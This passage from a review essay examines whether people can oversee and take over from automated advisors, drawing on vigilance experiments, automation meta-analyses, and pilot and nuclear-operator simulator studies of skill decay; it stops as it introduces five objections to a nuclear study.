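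Conditions might then change, perhaps because the hospital starts treating a different group of patients or a software update goes wrong, so that either advisor would be wrong in half the cases. In one such week the unpractised reviewer lets through 35 errors and the practised one 10. The new arrangement lets through 0.13 fewer errors in a normal week, so the 25 extra errors in a single bad week cancel nearly four years of improvement. If bad weeks come less often than that, the new arrangement still reduces errors on average. Half the advice being wrong is an extreme case, and a reviewer might notice within a day if they can still recognise a wrong answer.

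The table leaves out the harm that reviewers do by rejecting good advice. The unpractised reviewer catches 0.3 errors by the new advisor per 1,000 normal cases. If they also reject one correct recommendation in 1,000 and substitute a wrong decision, they add about one error and do more harm than good. *Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026), the abstract of a university talk, argues that people systematically mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore the advice just when it would help them most. It concludes that, like Odysseus having himself bound to the mast, they should commit in advance to defer to the AI.

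In normal conditions the numbers support Himmelreich. In the bad week they support the opposite conclusion, because even the unpractised reviewer catches 15 errors in 100 cases and would have to reject 30% of the good advice to cancel that out. Nearly all the value of being able to override this advisor comes from unusual periods. A hospital could sensibly tell its staff to defer in normal conditions, but somebody would then have to recognise when conditions had changed.

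### Why a better checker can leave less skill in reserve

The example assumed that the reviewer gets worse as the advisor gets better. Gan and Gan derive a similar result from the choices of an organisation trying to keep its costs down. In their model, staff look for a specified kind of error with help from an automated checker. They draw on evidence from three independent sources: what anyone could see without special training, what they can see using their own skill, and what the checker reports.

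The model uses signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Its measure of sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the evidence from faulty cases and the evidence from sound cases lie on average, in standard deviations. Because the sources are independent, their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

d′² = baseline + skill + checker

If staff are allowed to raise false alarms on 5% of sound cases, the share of errors they catch is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x.

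A baseline of 0.25 and a skill of 2.46 both appear in Gan and Gan's illustration. With these values and no checker, staff catch 50% of errors, and an extra unit of skill raises that to 61%. With a very good checker that contributes 16, staff catch 99.6%, and the extra unit raises that only to 99.7%. The extra skill costs as much to maintain as before but prevents far fewer errors while the checker works, so an organisation that weighs costs against benefits will pay for less of it.

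In the model, a better checker always reduces investment in skill if staff may raise false alarms on more than 2.28% of sound cases. Under a stricter limit it may not, because a little extra evidence can make further evidence more valuable. For example, staff who catch hardly any errors may need both skill and a checker before they can flag anything with enough confidence. A better checker still reduces investment in skill under the stricter limit if the checker and the baseline evidence together already catch at least half the errors. The result also depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and the argument could fail for those.

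As an illustration, Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in how informative their checker is. Each loses 15% of its skill per period unless it pays for practice or training, and its checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The table shows each organisation when its checker fails after working for a long stretch.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
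|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no training for the task would catch 12.6% of errors, so the organisation with the best checker starts the outage with staff who are only slightly better than novices. Bainbridge worried that designers would give too little thought to the operator, but the managers in this model foresee the loss of skill, bear the full consequences of every missed error, and still accept the loss because it is worth it on average. Over the long run, their organisation misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% for the organisation with the worst checker.

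An organisation that can't accept a 21.5% catch rate can set a minimum. Keeping enough skill to catch at least half the errors at any moment adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two. During an outage, the organisation can also ask staff to be more suspicious. If they raise false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, the catch rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, but following up the alarms takes a lot more work.

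The percentages follow from parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, so they don't predict what would happen in any real workplace. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has stopped working. An advisor that keeps giving confident wrong advice is a harder problem, because staff have to notice the failure, and the advice may sway them in the meantime.

### Retraining comes too late

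Gan and Gan show with simple arithmetic that if an organisation lets its staff's skill decline, retraining them after the advisor fails isn't enough. Suppose the staff need a skill level of 1 to meet the standard, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until the fourth period. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To be at 1 in the fourth period, they need a skill level of 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, when the advisor fails, which is 37% above the standard.

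The surplus grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods instead of four, the staff would have to start at about 2.09. They need less surplus if training is already under way or if they get practice from doing the work by hand during the outage. If the outage is short, they only have to last until it ends.

### Paying for a fallback

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, treat the worker's skill as an investment. In their model a firm has an AI system that outperforms its workers when it functions, and it decides how much of the work to route through them anyway. Keeping them involved lowers output today, but it maintains the skill the firm needs when the AI fails. The share of the work that has to go through a worker just to stop their skill declining is

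γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the probability that the AI fails, γ is how fast skill erodes when the AI does the work, and φ is how fast an involved worker learns. One of the paper's illustrations sets γ at 0.3 and φ at 0.5. With those values, a worker whose AI fails 45% of the time has to handle 57% of the work to stay level. If the AI fails 1% of the time, the figure is 98%, and the firm can preserve the skill only by giving up nearly all the benefit of the machine.

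That result depends on how people learn. Singh and her co-authors assume that workers learn most from a system that sometimes works and sometimes fails, so they learn hardly anything from a very reliable one. Under their more general formula, if workers learn simply from being involved while the AI functions, the required share is about 38% however rarely it fails. For a human reviewer, the required share therefore depends heavily on whether a case the advisor got right counts as practice. It probably does if the reviewer worked out an answer first, and may not if they only read the recommendation and agreed.

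In Singh and colleagues' model, a single firm whose workers can't leave invests less in their skill as it expects the AI to become more reliable. The investment doesn't depend on how good the AI's future output will be when it works, because the workers' skill adds to output only when the AI fails. Gan and Gan reach a different conclusion because the people in their model contribute evidence all the time. An advisor is closer to Gan and Gan's case when the reviewer knows things that the machine doesn't, as Hart did. It is closer to Singh and colleagues' case when the reviewer is a weaker judge of the same file and is there mainly in case the system goes down.

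Workers who can change jobs may prefer an employer who lets them build skill, which gives firms a reason to keep them involved even when the firms don't need a fallback. But a firm that trains people may lose them to a competitor. The model predicts that when workers give little weight to the skill a job builds, competing firms invest less in skill than a single firm without competitors would. In one example, one of two identical firms ends up building workers' skill while the other hires people who already have it, and the second firm earns more.

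Both models are based on the assumption that skill fades without use. Testing whether it does, and how fast, requires evidence such as the colonoscopy records from before and after AI was introduced.

### When nobody needs the skill any more

All of this assumes that the old skill will still be useful when the machine fails, which may be false. The surgeon Nabil Chehade, whom Tanner quotes, used to worry that younger doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they don't need to, because the technology now lets surgeons deal with many of those complications without open surgery. A hospital that had insisted that every surgeon stay practised in the old technique might have spent a lot of money, and made some patients less comfortable, to preserve a skill that was becoming obsolete.

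It would be a mistake to dismiss this as complacency.

Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve can be small or zero if something else gives protection in time. A second checker may still be informative, the decision may be able to wait, the organisation may be able to suspend the service, or an outside expert may arrive before the next important decision. In Chehade's example, better instruments replaced open surgery as the way to make repairs.

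However, the replacement has to work when the first system fails, and a second AI model that learned from the same data may make the same mistakes. The replacement would also handle only "many" complications, so a hospital still needs somebody who can operate the old way for the rest. A few specialists on call might be enough if failures came one at a time, but not if two hundred hospitals used the same advisor and a faulty update reached all of them on the same morning.

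Chehade's worry faded over fifteen or twenty years, but he doesn't say how patients fared in between, when younger surgeons already lacked the skill and the instruments could not yet make up for it. An organisation that expects technology to close such a gap still has to manage until it does.

Open surgery also differs from much of what an advisor replaces, because it is a way of repairing damage. A surgeon who can't do it can still see that the patient is bleeding and call someone who can. With a diagnostic advisor, the skill at risk is often the ability to see that something is wrong. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a *Newsweek* summit on AI in health that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and asked which skills clinicians need to retain. There is a strong case for including the ability to recognise a failure,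 since without it nobody would know to call the specialist or switch to the backup.

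## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and taking over

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how well people notice rare signals, and their experiments separately test several steps in Bainbridge's argument. Some steps are fairly well supported, while the evidence for others comes from a few small experiments with conflicting results.

### The half-hour limit

Bainbridge's half-hour limit goes back to Norman Mackworth, who wanted to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. In his test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a pointer step around a blank white face once every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. They missed many more skips after the first half hour and did not improve again during a long session. A half-hour break restored their performance completely,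 and a phone call urging them to try harder also helped. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute the call's effect to the interruption rather than the encouragement.

The decline was smaller than Bainbridge's wording suggests. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book, puts it at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In many later experiments, performance stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss came in the first 15. After that, people still do the job, but less well than at the start.

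How soon people get worse at monitoring also depends on the task. On very demanding tasks, it can happen within a few minutes. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to monitor, people hardly got worse over several hours, but they missed signals throughout.

Mackworth's signals were also frequent compared with those in an automated plant, averaging one every 100 seconds. The same chapter reports that people who train with frequent signals later detect more than people who train with rare ones, whether the signals in the test are frequent or rare. If this carries over to reviewers, years of working with a nearly perfect advisor would prepare them poorly for a week in which half its advice is wrong.

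Researchers still disagree about what gets worse. In signal detection theory, observers may lose sensitivity, meaning they become worse at telling signals from background, or they may want more evidence before they report anything. Reviewers in the 1970s mostly favoured the second explanation. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, pointed to a real loss of sensitivity in a wide range of tasks. Critics replied that this could be an artefact. If observers almost never raise false alarms to begin with, extra caution makes them miss more signals without reducing their false alarms, and the standard calculation then shows a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens but don't think it explains every case.

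If an organisation relies on an observer as a safety barrier, it matters whether the observer misses signals out of caution or because they can no longer distinguish them. A manager can ask cautious staff to report more doubtful cases and accept the false alarms, but this would help much less with staff who can no longer tell the difference.

### Experts who set their own pace

Vigilance has been studied far more in the laboratory than at work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found 608 publications on vigilance but only four real-world studies. One, from 1944, reported that radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes. Another found no decline among 16 radar operators. A third found that airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for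 20 minutes. In the fourth, Norwegian radiologists found about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases but also recalled 19% fewer healthy women for unnecessary tests.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the work of 360 experts who had read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over as many as 200 women in a row, which took most of them more than two hours. They also became faster and raised fewer false alarms. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman. The records included batches that two experts had read in opposite orders, and both experts showed the same pattern, which suggests that it was not caused by easier cases coming later in the session.

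A mammogram stays on the screen until the expert decides, whereas Mackworth's pointer skipped and moved on. The experts also chose when to take breaks. Someone who reviews an advisor's recommendations at a desk usually has both advantages, so the half-hour limit probably doesn't apply directly to them. It fits better where the event is brief and the equipment sets the pace. However, the English study examined tiredness and attention, not how a machine's suggestion affects an expert's reading.

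### Steering and watching

Between 1979 and 1982, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel ran experiments in which some people steered a symbol on a screen to follow a target and others watched an autopilot do it. When the experimenters changed how the system responded to the controls, the people who were steering noticed sooner, probably because they could feel the change through the control stick.

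A reviewer of written recommendations has no control stick, so that advantage matters mainly for controllers. They also found, more relevantly for advisors, that people who first practised by steering were later better at detecting failures while watching than people who had practised only by watching. This supports Bainbridge's view that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it.

People who monitor a system sometimes detect failures better than those who control it by hand, as they did in a 1977 study by Renwick Curry and Arye Ephrath. Manual control takes effort, and a person busy flying may have little attention left to notice that something is wrong.

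### Consistent machines and complacency

Someone who supervises a machine usually has other work to do. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment in which 24 adults did three tasks at once on a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks by hand, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the system missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

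For half of the participants, the system consistently caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block or 9 of the 16 in every block. For the other half, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The two groups at first caught about the same share of the malfunctions that the system missed, but from the second block onwards the group with the inconsistent system caught significantly more. That group was soon catching more than 80%, while the other group's detection rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the system off for the last 20 minutes, the group that had used the consistent system improved but did not catch up.

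It made no significant difference whether the consistent system caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions or 9. Even when the system was poor enough to miss seven, people failed to compensate as long as its performance stayed constant. This does not fit well with the idea that good performance makes people complacent. Parasuraman and his co-authors suggest that people judge a consistent machine early and then stop revising their judgment.

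Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) also reported that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether or not the system was consistent. The problem therefore arose when other work competed for their attention, as it usually does in workplaces that automate to save time.

The evidence that this was complacency is indirect, because the experimenters counted missed failures but did not record how often people looked at the gauges. They had also told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, while warning them that the system was imperfect, so people who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. Employers give much the same instruction, so the result may still be a fair guide to what happens at work. According to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), experts show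 complacency too, and simple practice does not overcome it.

### When the expert system fails

A person who notices a failure still has to do the machine's job. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules to make decisions, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions afterwards. Participants who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they process information passively when a machine decides for them.

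This became a standard argument for intermediate automation, in which the machine helps but the person stays involved, though not all of Endsley's own results supported it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, describes a similar comparison on a dynamic control task. Awareness tended to be better with more automation, and the degree of automation had almost no relationship to how well people performed when they went back to manual control.

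Short periods of automation may do no lasting harm. In a separate 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people complete four cycles of ten minutes of manual work, ten minutes with one task automated, and ten more minutes of manual work. They did not perform significantly worse after the automated periods, but each group had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

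### Eighteen experiments together

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) sums up the lumberjack effect as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". The more a machine does, the more it helps while it works and the worse people perform when it fails. His main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis he published with Linda Onnasch and two other colleagues. It covers 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

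The researchers gave manual work a rank of 0 and ranked the automated conditions in each experiment from 1 upwards by their degree of automation. Every pair of conditions within an experiment could be ranked. They then ranked the results, giving the better of two conditions a higher rank if the difference was significant and tying them otherwise. They used ranks because few of the original papers reported how large the effects were.

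They compared the two sets of ranks using Kendall's tau, which is based on whether the condition with more automation had the better result in each pair of conditions. Tau is +1 if it did in every pair, −1 if it had the worse result in every pair, and 0 if there is no overall tendency. Suppose an experiment has three aids, where the two simpler ones tie and the most automated one does worse than both. Two of the three pairs show a decline and one is a tie, so tau, with the usual correction for ties, is −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.816.

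The researchers averaged tau across experiments, with these results:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p | As predicted | No clear relationship | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 | 0.0005 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Performance on return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

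The p-value is the chance of getting an average at least this far from zero in the predicted direction if the degree of automation made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

There is strong evidence that automation helps while it works, but much weaker evidence that more automation makes takeovers worse. The latter comes from nine experiments, four of which did not show the effect. The tests were also one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the direction the researchers expected. This is defensible when theory clearly predicts the direction, but two-tailed tests would double the p-values to about 0.06 for return to manual control and 0.10 for situation awareness, and neither would be significant.

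A tau of zero in one of these experiments doesn't prove that automation had no effect, because many of the experiments were small and the method counts any nonsignificant difference as a tie. The method can also make a slight effect look large, because tau depends on the order of the results and not on the size of the differences between them.

The figure for situation awareness is also problematic because it combines two kinds of measurement. In some experiments researchers asked people what was going on, but in others they inferred a loss of awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice. Someone can follow wrong advice out of deference while knowing what the instruments show. Wickens himself calls the effect on awareness weak and points out that its correlation with the degree of automation does not establish a cause.

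### Analysing information and choosing the action

The most influential finding in the meta-analysis is that people are much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine chooses actions for them. Six of the experiments compared machines that only gather or analyse information with machines that also choose an action. In those six, the average tau for routine performance rose to +0.68, and the average for return to manual control fell to −0.90. The researchers' explanation is that people remember better what they have produced themselves, so choosing an action keeps them aware of the situation. Where takeovers matter, they recommend keeping people involved in decisions.

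On this account, a sepsis system that estimates risk is safe, but one that recommends a dose of fluids is dangerous. That would be a serious concern about most advisory systems, but the evidence is limited because only two of the six experiments measured return to manual control, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which 56 engineering students learned to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or jammed or a sensor failed, the students had to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the oxygen level steady by hand in the meantime. One group worked without help throughout. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, the third had one that also recommended what to do, and the fourth had one that carried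 out the whole response once the student approved it.

All the groups worked by hand for the first 40 minutes. The three aided groups then had their aids for two hours before going back to working by hand. With the aids, they diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. The most automated aid brought the largest gains. Students using it identified faults in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for those using the other two aids.

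Manzey and colleagues measured in three ways how students performed when they returned to manual work. The share of correct diagnoses did not change significantly, and students identified faults faster than at the start, presumably because they had practised. Only the third measure, how long the oxygen level was out of range, showed a disadvantage for students whose aid had carried out the response. They did slightly worse than at the start, while those who had received only a diagnosis or a recommendation did considerably better.

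This is the pattern in the worked example of Kendall's tau, and it enters the meta-analysis as −0.816. A weak effect on one of three measures therefore supplies half of the evidence for the −0.90. The result also puts the boundary one stage later, between choosing an action and carrying it out. Students took over well when the machine had only recommended what to do, but had trouble when it had also acted.

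In his talk, Wickens describes an experiment that is hard to classify for a related reason. Participants at the University of Michigan moved a simulated robot arm past obstacles by hand, by following an orange guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. After six trials without a failure, the experimenters entered the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. The autopilot had helped most while it worked but was associated with the worst performance when it failed. The line alone had also helped, and performance hardly suffered when it was wrong. Wickens classes the line as support for situation awareness, but a line that shows where to go looks a lot like a recommendation. If it is one, the experiment also suggests that failures hurt performance more when the machine acts on its recommendation than when it only gives one.

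None of this shows that automation that recommends actions is harmless. In a second experiment that Wickens describes, people with experience of air traffic control received advice on how to keep aircraft apart, and they did much worse the first time the advice was wrong. But giving people wrong advice doesn't test how well they would do without the advisor, because a person can be badly misled by a recommendation and still do the job well without one.

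### Learned yesterday

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested students, and a fifteenth tested Air Force personnel who were new to the task. The other three tested experts. The researchers saw no sign that experience changed the lumberjack effect, but three experiments are too few to tell. Other researchers dispute whether the effect appears among professionals at all.

Experimenters also have trouble making failures as rare as they are in real operation. If the automation in Parasuraman's experiment had missed only one malfunction in 1,000, a participant would have had something to catch about once in ten hours. Researchers therefore use much less reliable machines, or stage a single failure after an hour or two of faultless work. Participants know they are in an experiment and may well suspect that something will go wrong, while an operator on an ordinary night shift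 has less reason to suspect it.

The biggest gap is in the evidence on deskilling. The Berlin students learned their task one day and had the aids for two hours the next, which left hardly any time for a skill to fade. They were also still improving with practice, which could hide a small loss. An experienced operator has mostly stopped improving, so a loss would be easier to see, but it might take years to appear. The skill might also last longer because the operator spent years building it. These experiments can show how people lose track of a situation, or neglect to check a machine, within a few hours. They provide almost no evidence about how fast a professional's skill declines, or about newcomers who never learn to work without the machine.

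## Simulator studies with working pilots and reactor operators

Unlike the students in most laboratory experiments, airline pilots and reactor operators spent years learning to do their work before machines took over much of it. Researchers have tested both groups in simulators that reproduce a whole cockpit or control room. The pilot studies mainly test whether a practised skill fades, and the reactor studies test whether more automation leaves a crew worse off when something breaks.

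### Steering and thinking

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and tracks the aircraft's position. All had learned to fly from the basic instruments, but only two still practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off.

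The researchers first had the pilots steer by hand along a programmed route, and counted an error if they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. On arrival, pilots missed one of 48 altitudes with the autopilot on and five of 48 in each of two hand-flown conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. They made few errors on the final approach but had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. There, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and two of 32 in the other.

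The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the computer. Fifteen of the 16 still remembered how to tune a beacon, but seven misjudged where to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The others tended to lose track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally works out.

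The researchers also secretly disabled the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures, and then introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Followed the false reading into trouble | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| Pilot's heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
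| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but all five who did not check the other altimeters left their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who did check. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said that their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. A real crew might have done better, because the simulator copilot worked for the researchers and had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

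Bainbridge thought that the fine sense of how much to adjust the controls was especially likely to fade without use. These results, however, suggest that steering, once learned thoroughly, lasts better than the ability to keep track of a flight or work out what has failed. They do fit her other claim, that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. This is a problem for anyone relying on people to override an advisor, because an advisor takes over diagnosis and leaves the steering to them.

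Casner and his co-authors tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. There is also no common scale for comparing a missed altitude with a misread altimeter. The pilots had also practised some skills more than others. Eleven of them sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but none practised with beacons. Differences in practice probably don't explain all the results, because the pilots mostly coped without the flight director even though hardly any of them practised without it.

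An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe did follow the same people over time. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported training pilots to proficiency, stopping them from flying for four months and testing them again. Their control of the aircraft held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their grasp of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot watches the automatic system every week and could in principle maintain these skills by following what it does.

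Casner and his co-authors suspected that many pilots don't follow the flight. Roughly every two minutes, they asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers attribute this to a loss of skill in pilots who had got out of the habit of following the flight. But daydreaming in the simulator may itself cause mistakes, even in a pilot whose skill is intact. The correlation is also uncertain because the study had only 16 pilots, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.83.

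### Recent practice and manual approaches

Other researchers measured hand flying in more detail and found a greater decline in skill. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots who had just passed a regular licence check. Each flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Cloud then hid the runway, and the pilot had to climb away. An examiner judged 22% of the pilots tolerable but notably weak.

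In a 2010 simulator study by Ebbatson and three co-authors, how well pilots flew by hand depended more on how much hand flying they had done recently than on how much they had done over the longer term. Recent practice affected airspeed control, among other things, which is worrying because investigators often cite poor speed control in accidents involving manual flying. The study also linked very recent flying to the way pilots moved the controls. Bainbridge had written that an out-of-practice operator over-corrects and makes the process swing. In Ebbatson's simulator, the pilots whom examiners rated as weaker did move the control wheel more on the approach, and their aircraft wandered from side to side more than twice as much.

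Ebbatson suggested repeating the test with long-haul pilots, who land much less often. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline scheduled randomly chosen pilots instead of asking for volunteers, who might have been unusually good. The autopilot failed during a simulated approach to Munich, and the pilots had to follow the radio beams to the runway by hand.

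| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Average sideways error (display units) | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Average vertical error (display units) | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Went outside the limits for a licence test | 7 of 27 | 2 of 30 |

The captains' errors were more than twice as large and varied much more from one pilot to another. Haslbeck and colleagues report correlations of 0.73 and 0.74 between a pilot's group and the two kinds of error. The difference between the groups in how many pilots went outside the licence limits is less certain, because so few did. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

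Haslbeck and his co-authors chose two groups that were as different as possible, which makes the cause of any difference in their performance hard to identify. The captains were 20 years older than the first officers and flew a much heavier aircraft. The captains' latest simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers were said to have practised manual flying.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger study, separated some of these differences by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: long-haul captains, long-haul first officers, short-haul captains and short-haul first officers. Fleet was the best predictor of accuracy, with long-haul pilots flying less accurately. This counts against age or rank as the main cause, since either would have made captains do worse in both fleets. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than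 total experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

These results don't contradict those of Casner and his co-authors, who also noticed some rustiness in hand flying. A pilot can hold a speed less steadily than before and still not stray by 10 knots. Together, the studies suggest that hand flying becomes less precise without practice, but that experienced pilots usually keep enough skill to stay within broad limits. If flying done in the past few weeks matters more than flying done over the past twenty years, pilots may also recover the lost skill fairly quickly, as the trainers in Wiener and Curry's article had thought.

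### Why a correlation is not a decline

Haslbeck and Hoermann selected their pilots at random, which made the sample more representative, but they did not randomly assign them to short or long flights. Pilots or their airlines may choose a fleet for reasons related to how the pilots fly. Choice is an even bigger problem with Ebbatson's measure of recent practice, because pilots who enjoy hand flying and are good at it may do more of it. Recent practice would then correlate with better performance even if it had no effect. Comparing each pilot's performance before and after a change in how much they flew by hand would avoid most of this problem.

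Comparing fleets also doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots make few landings mainly because their flights are long, and they would make few even without an autopilot. A 1995 study by Veillette, which Haslbeck and his co-authors summarise, comes closer to isolating that effect. Airline pilots used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal path when flying by hand than pilots used to conventional ones, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

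Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 US airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate on all five, although they believed they were still highly skilled. They had no briefing beforehand, which made the test more like a real emergency but also harder than a normal examination. Without an earlier score, we can't tell how much of the shortfall was due to a decline in skill. The pilots in Ebbatson's study were less confident, and 77% said their manual flying had deteriorated.

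By contrast, Puentes's *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots* found no significant difference between traditional and advanced cockpits in voluntary reports of poorly controlled approaches that pilots had flown by hand. But pilots wrote these reports because an approach had gone badly, so they can't show how often pilots in each kind of cockpit fly a good one.

Gan and Gan conclude that none of the aviation evidence isolates the mechanism. They propose linking records of what people do at work to repeated tests of their performance without the machine. The claim that automation erodes flying skill by reducing practice is well supported, but nobody will have a good estimate of how fast this happens until someone does such a study of pilots.

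### A stuck valve and a computerised procedure

The reactor studies test trained crews in single sessions, so long disuse matters less in them. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the lumberjack effect applied to experts. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that few studies in the 2014 meta-analysis had used anyone other than students. Only one of those, a study of air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a return to manual control, and it found no clear relationship between that performance and the degree of automation.

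Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator. A computerised system helped the crews carry out written procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief valves. Each crew worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing levels of automation.

In every scenario, a relief valve stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island, and the crew had to close a second valve to block it. The crew could first see the fault during a test of the valves that took about half an hour. A disturbance followed, such as a leak or a pump failure, and later the reactor shut down automatically. Both events made the relief valves open again. If the crew was slow to block the faulty one, the plant cooled too fast and lost coolant.

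The degree of automation made no significant difference to how quickly or how well crews handled this, or to their workload. Situation awareness was better with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But with more automation, operators also reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulties from being out of the loop.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a talk by the two researchers, gives the statistics in its slides. Leaving aside stable differences between people, the degree of automation accounted for 41% of the variation in the ratings of cooperation and 20% in the ratings of being out of the loop. The slides give 30% for awareness, but that figure is for a steady upward trend across the four conditions. The comparable figure for awareness is about 11%, from an overall test that was borderline (p = 0.05). The operators' complaints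 were therefore a stronger result than their improved awareness.

The talk also describes two earlier studies that fit the pattern. In a 2002 experiment in a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on how people handled failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers, and they all worked alone and did not have to use the system. In the 2009 study, an automatic system took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help when something failed. Experts reviewed the records and identified 17 cases in which operators had probably fallen out of the loop, but closer analysis did not show the expected drop in performance.

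### Five objections

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; "DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues welcomed the nuclear experiment but replied that it did not test their claim, and raised five objections.

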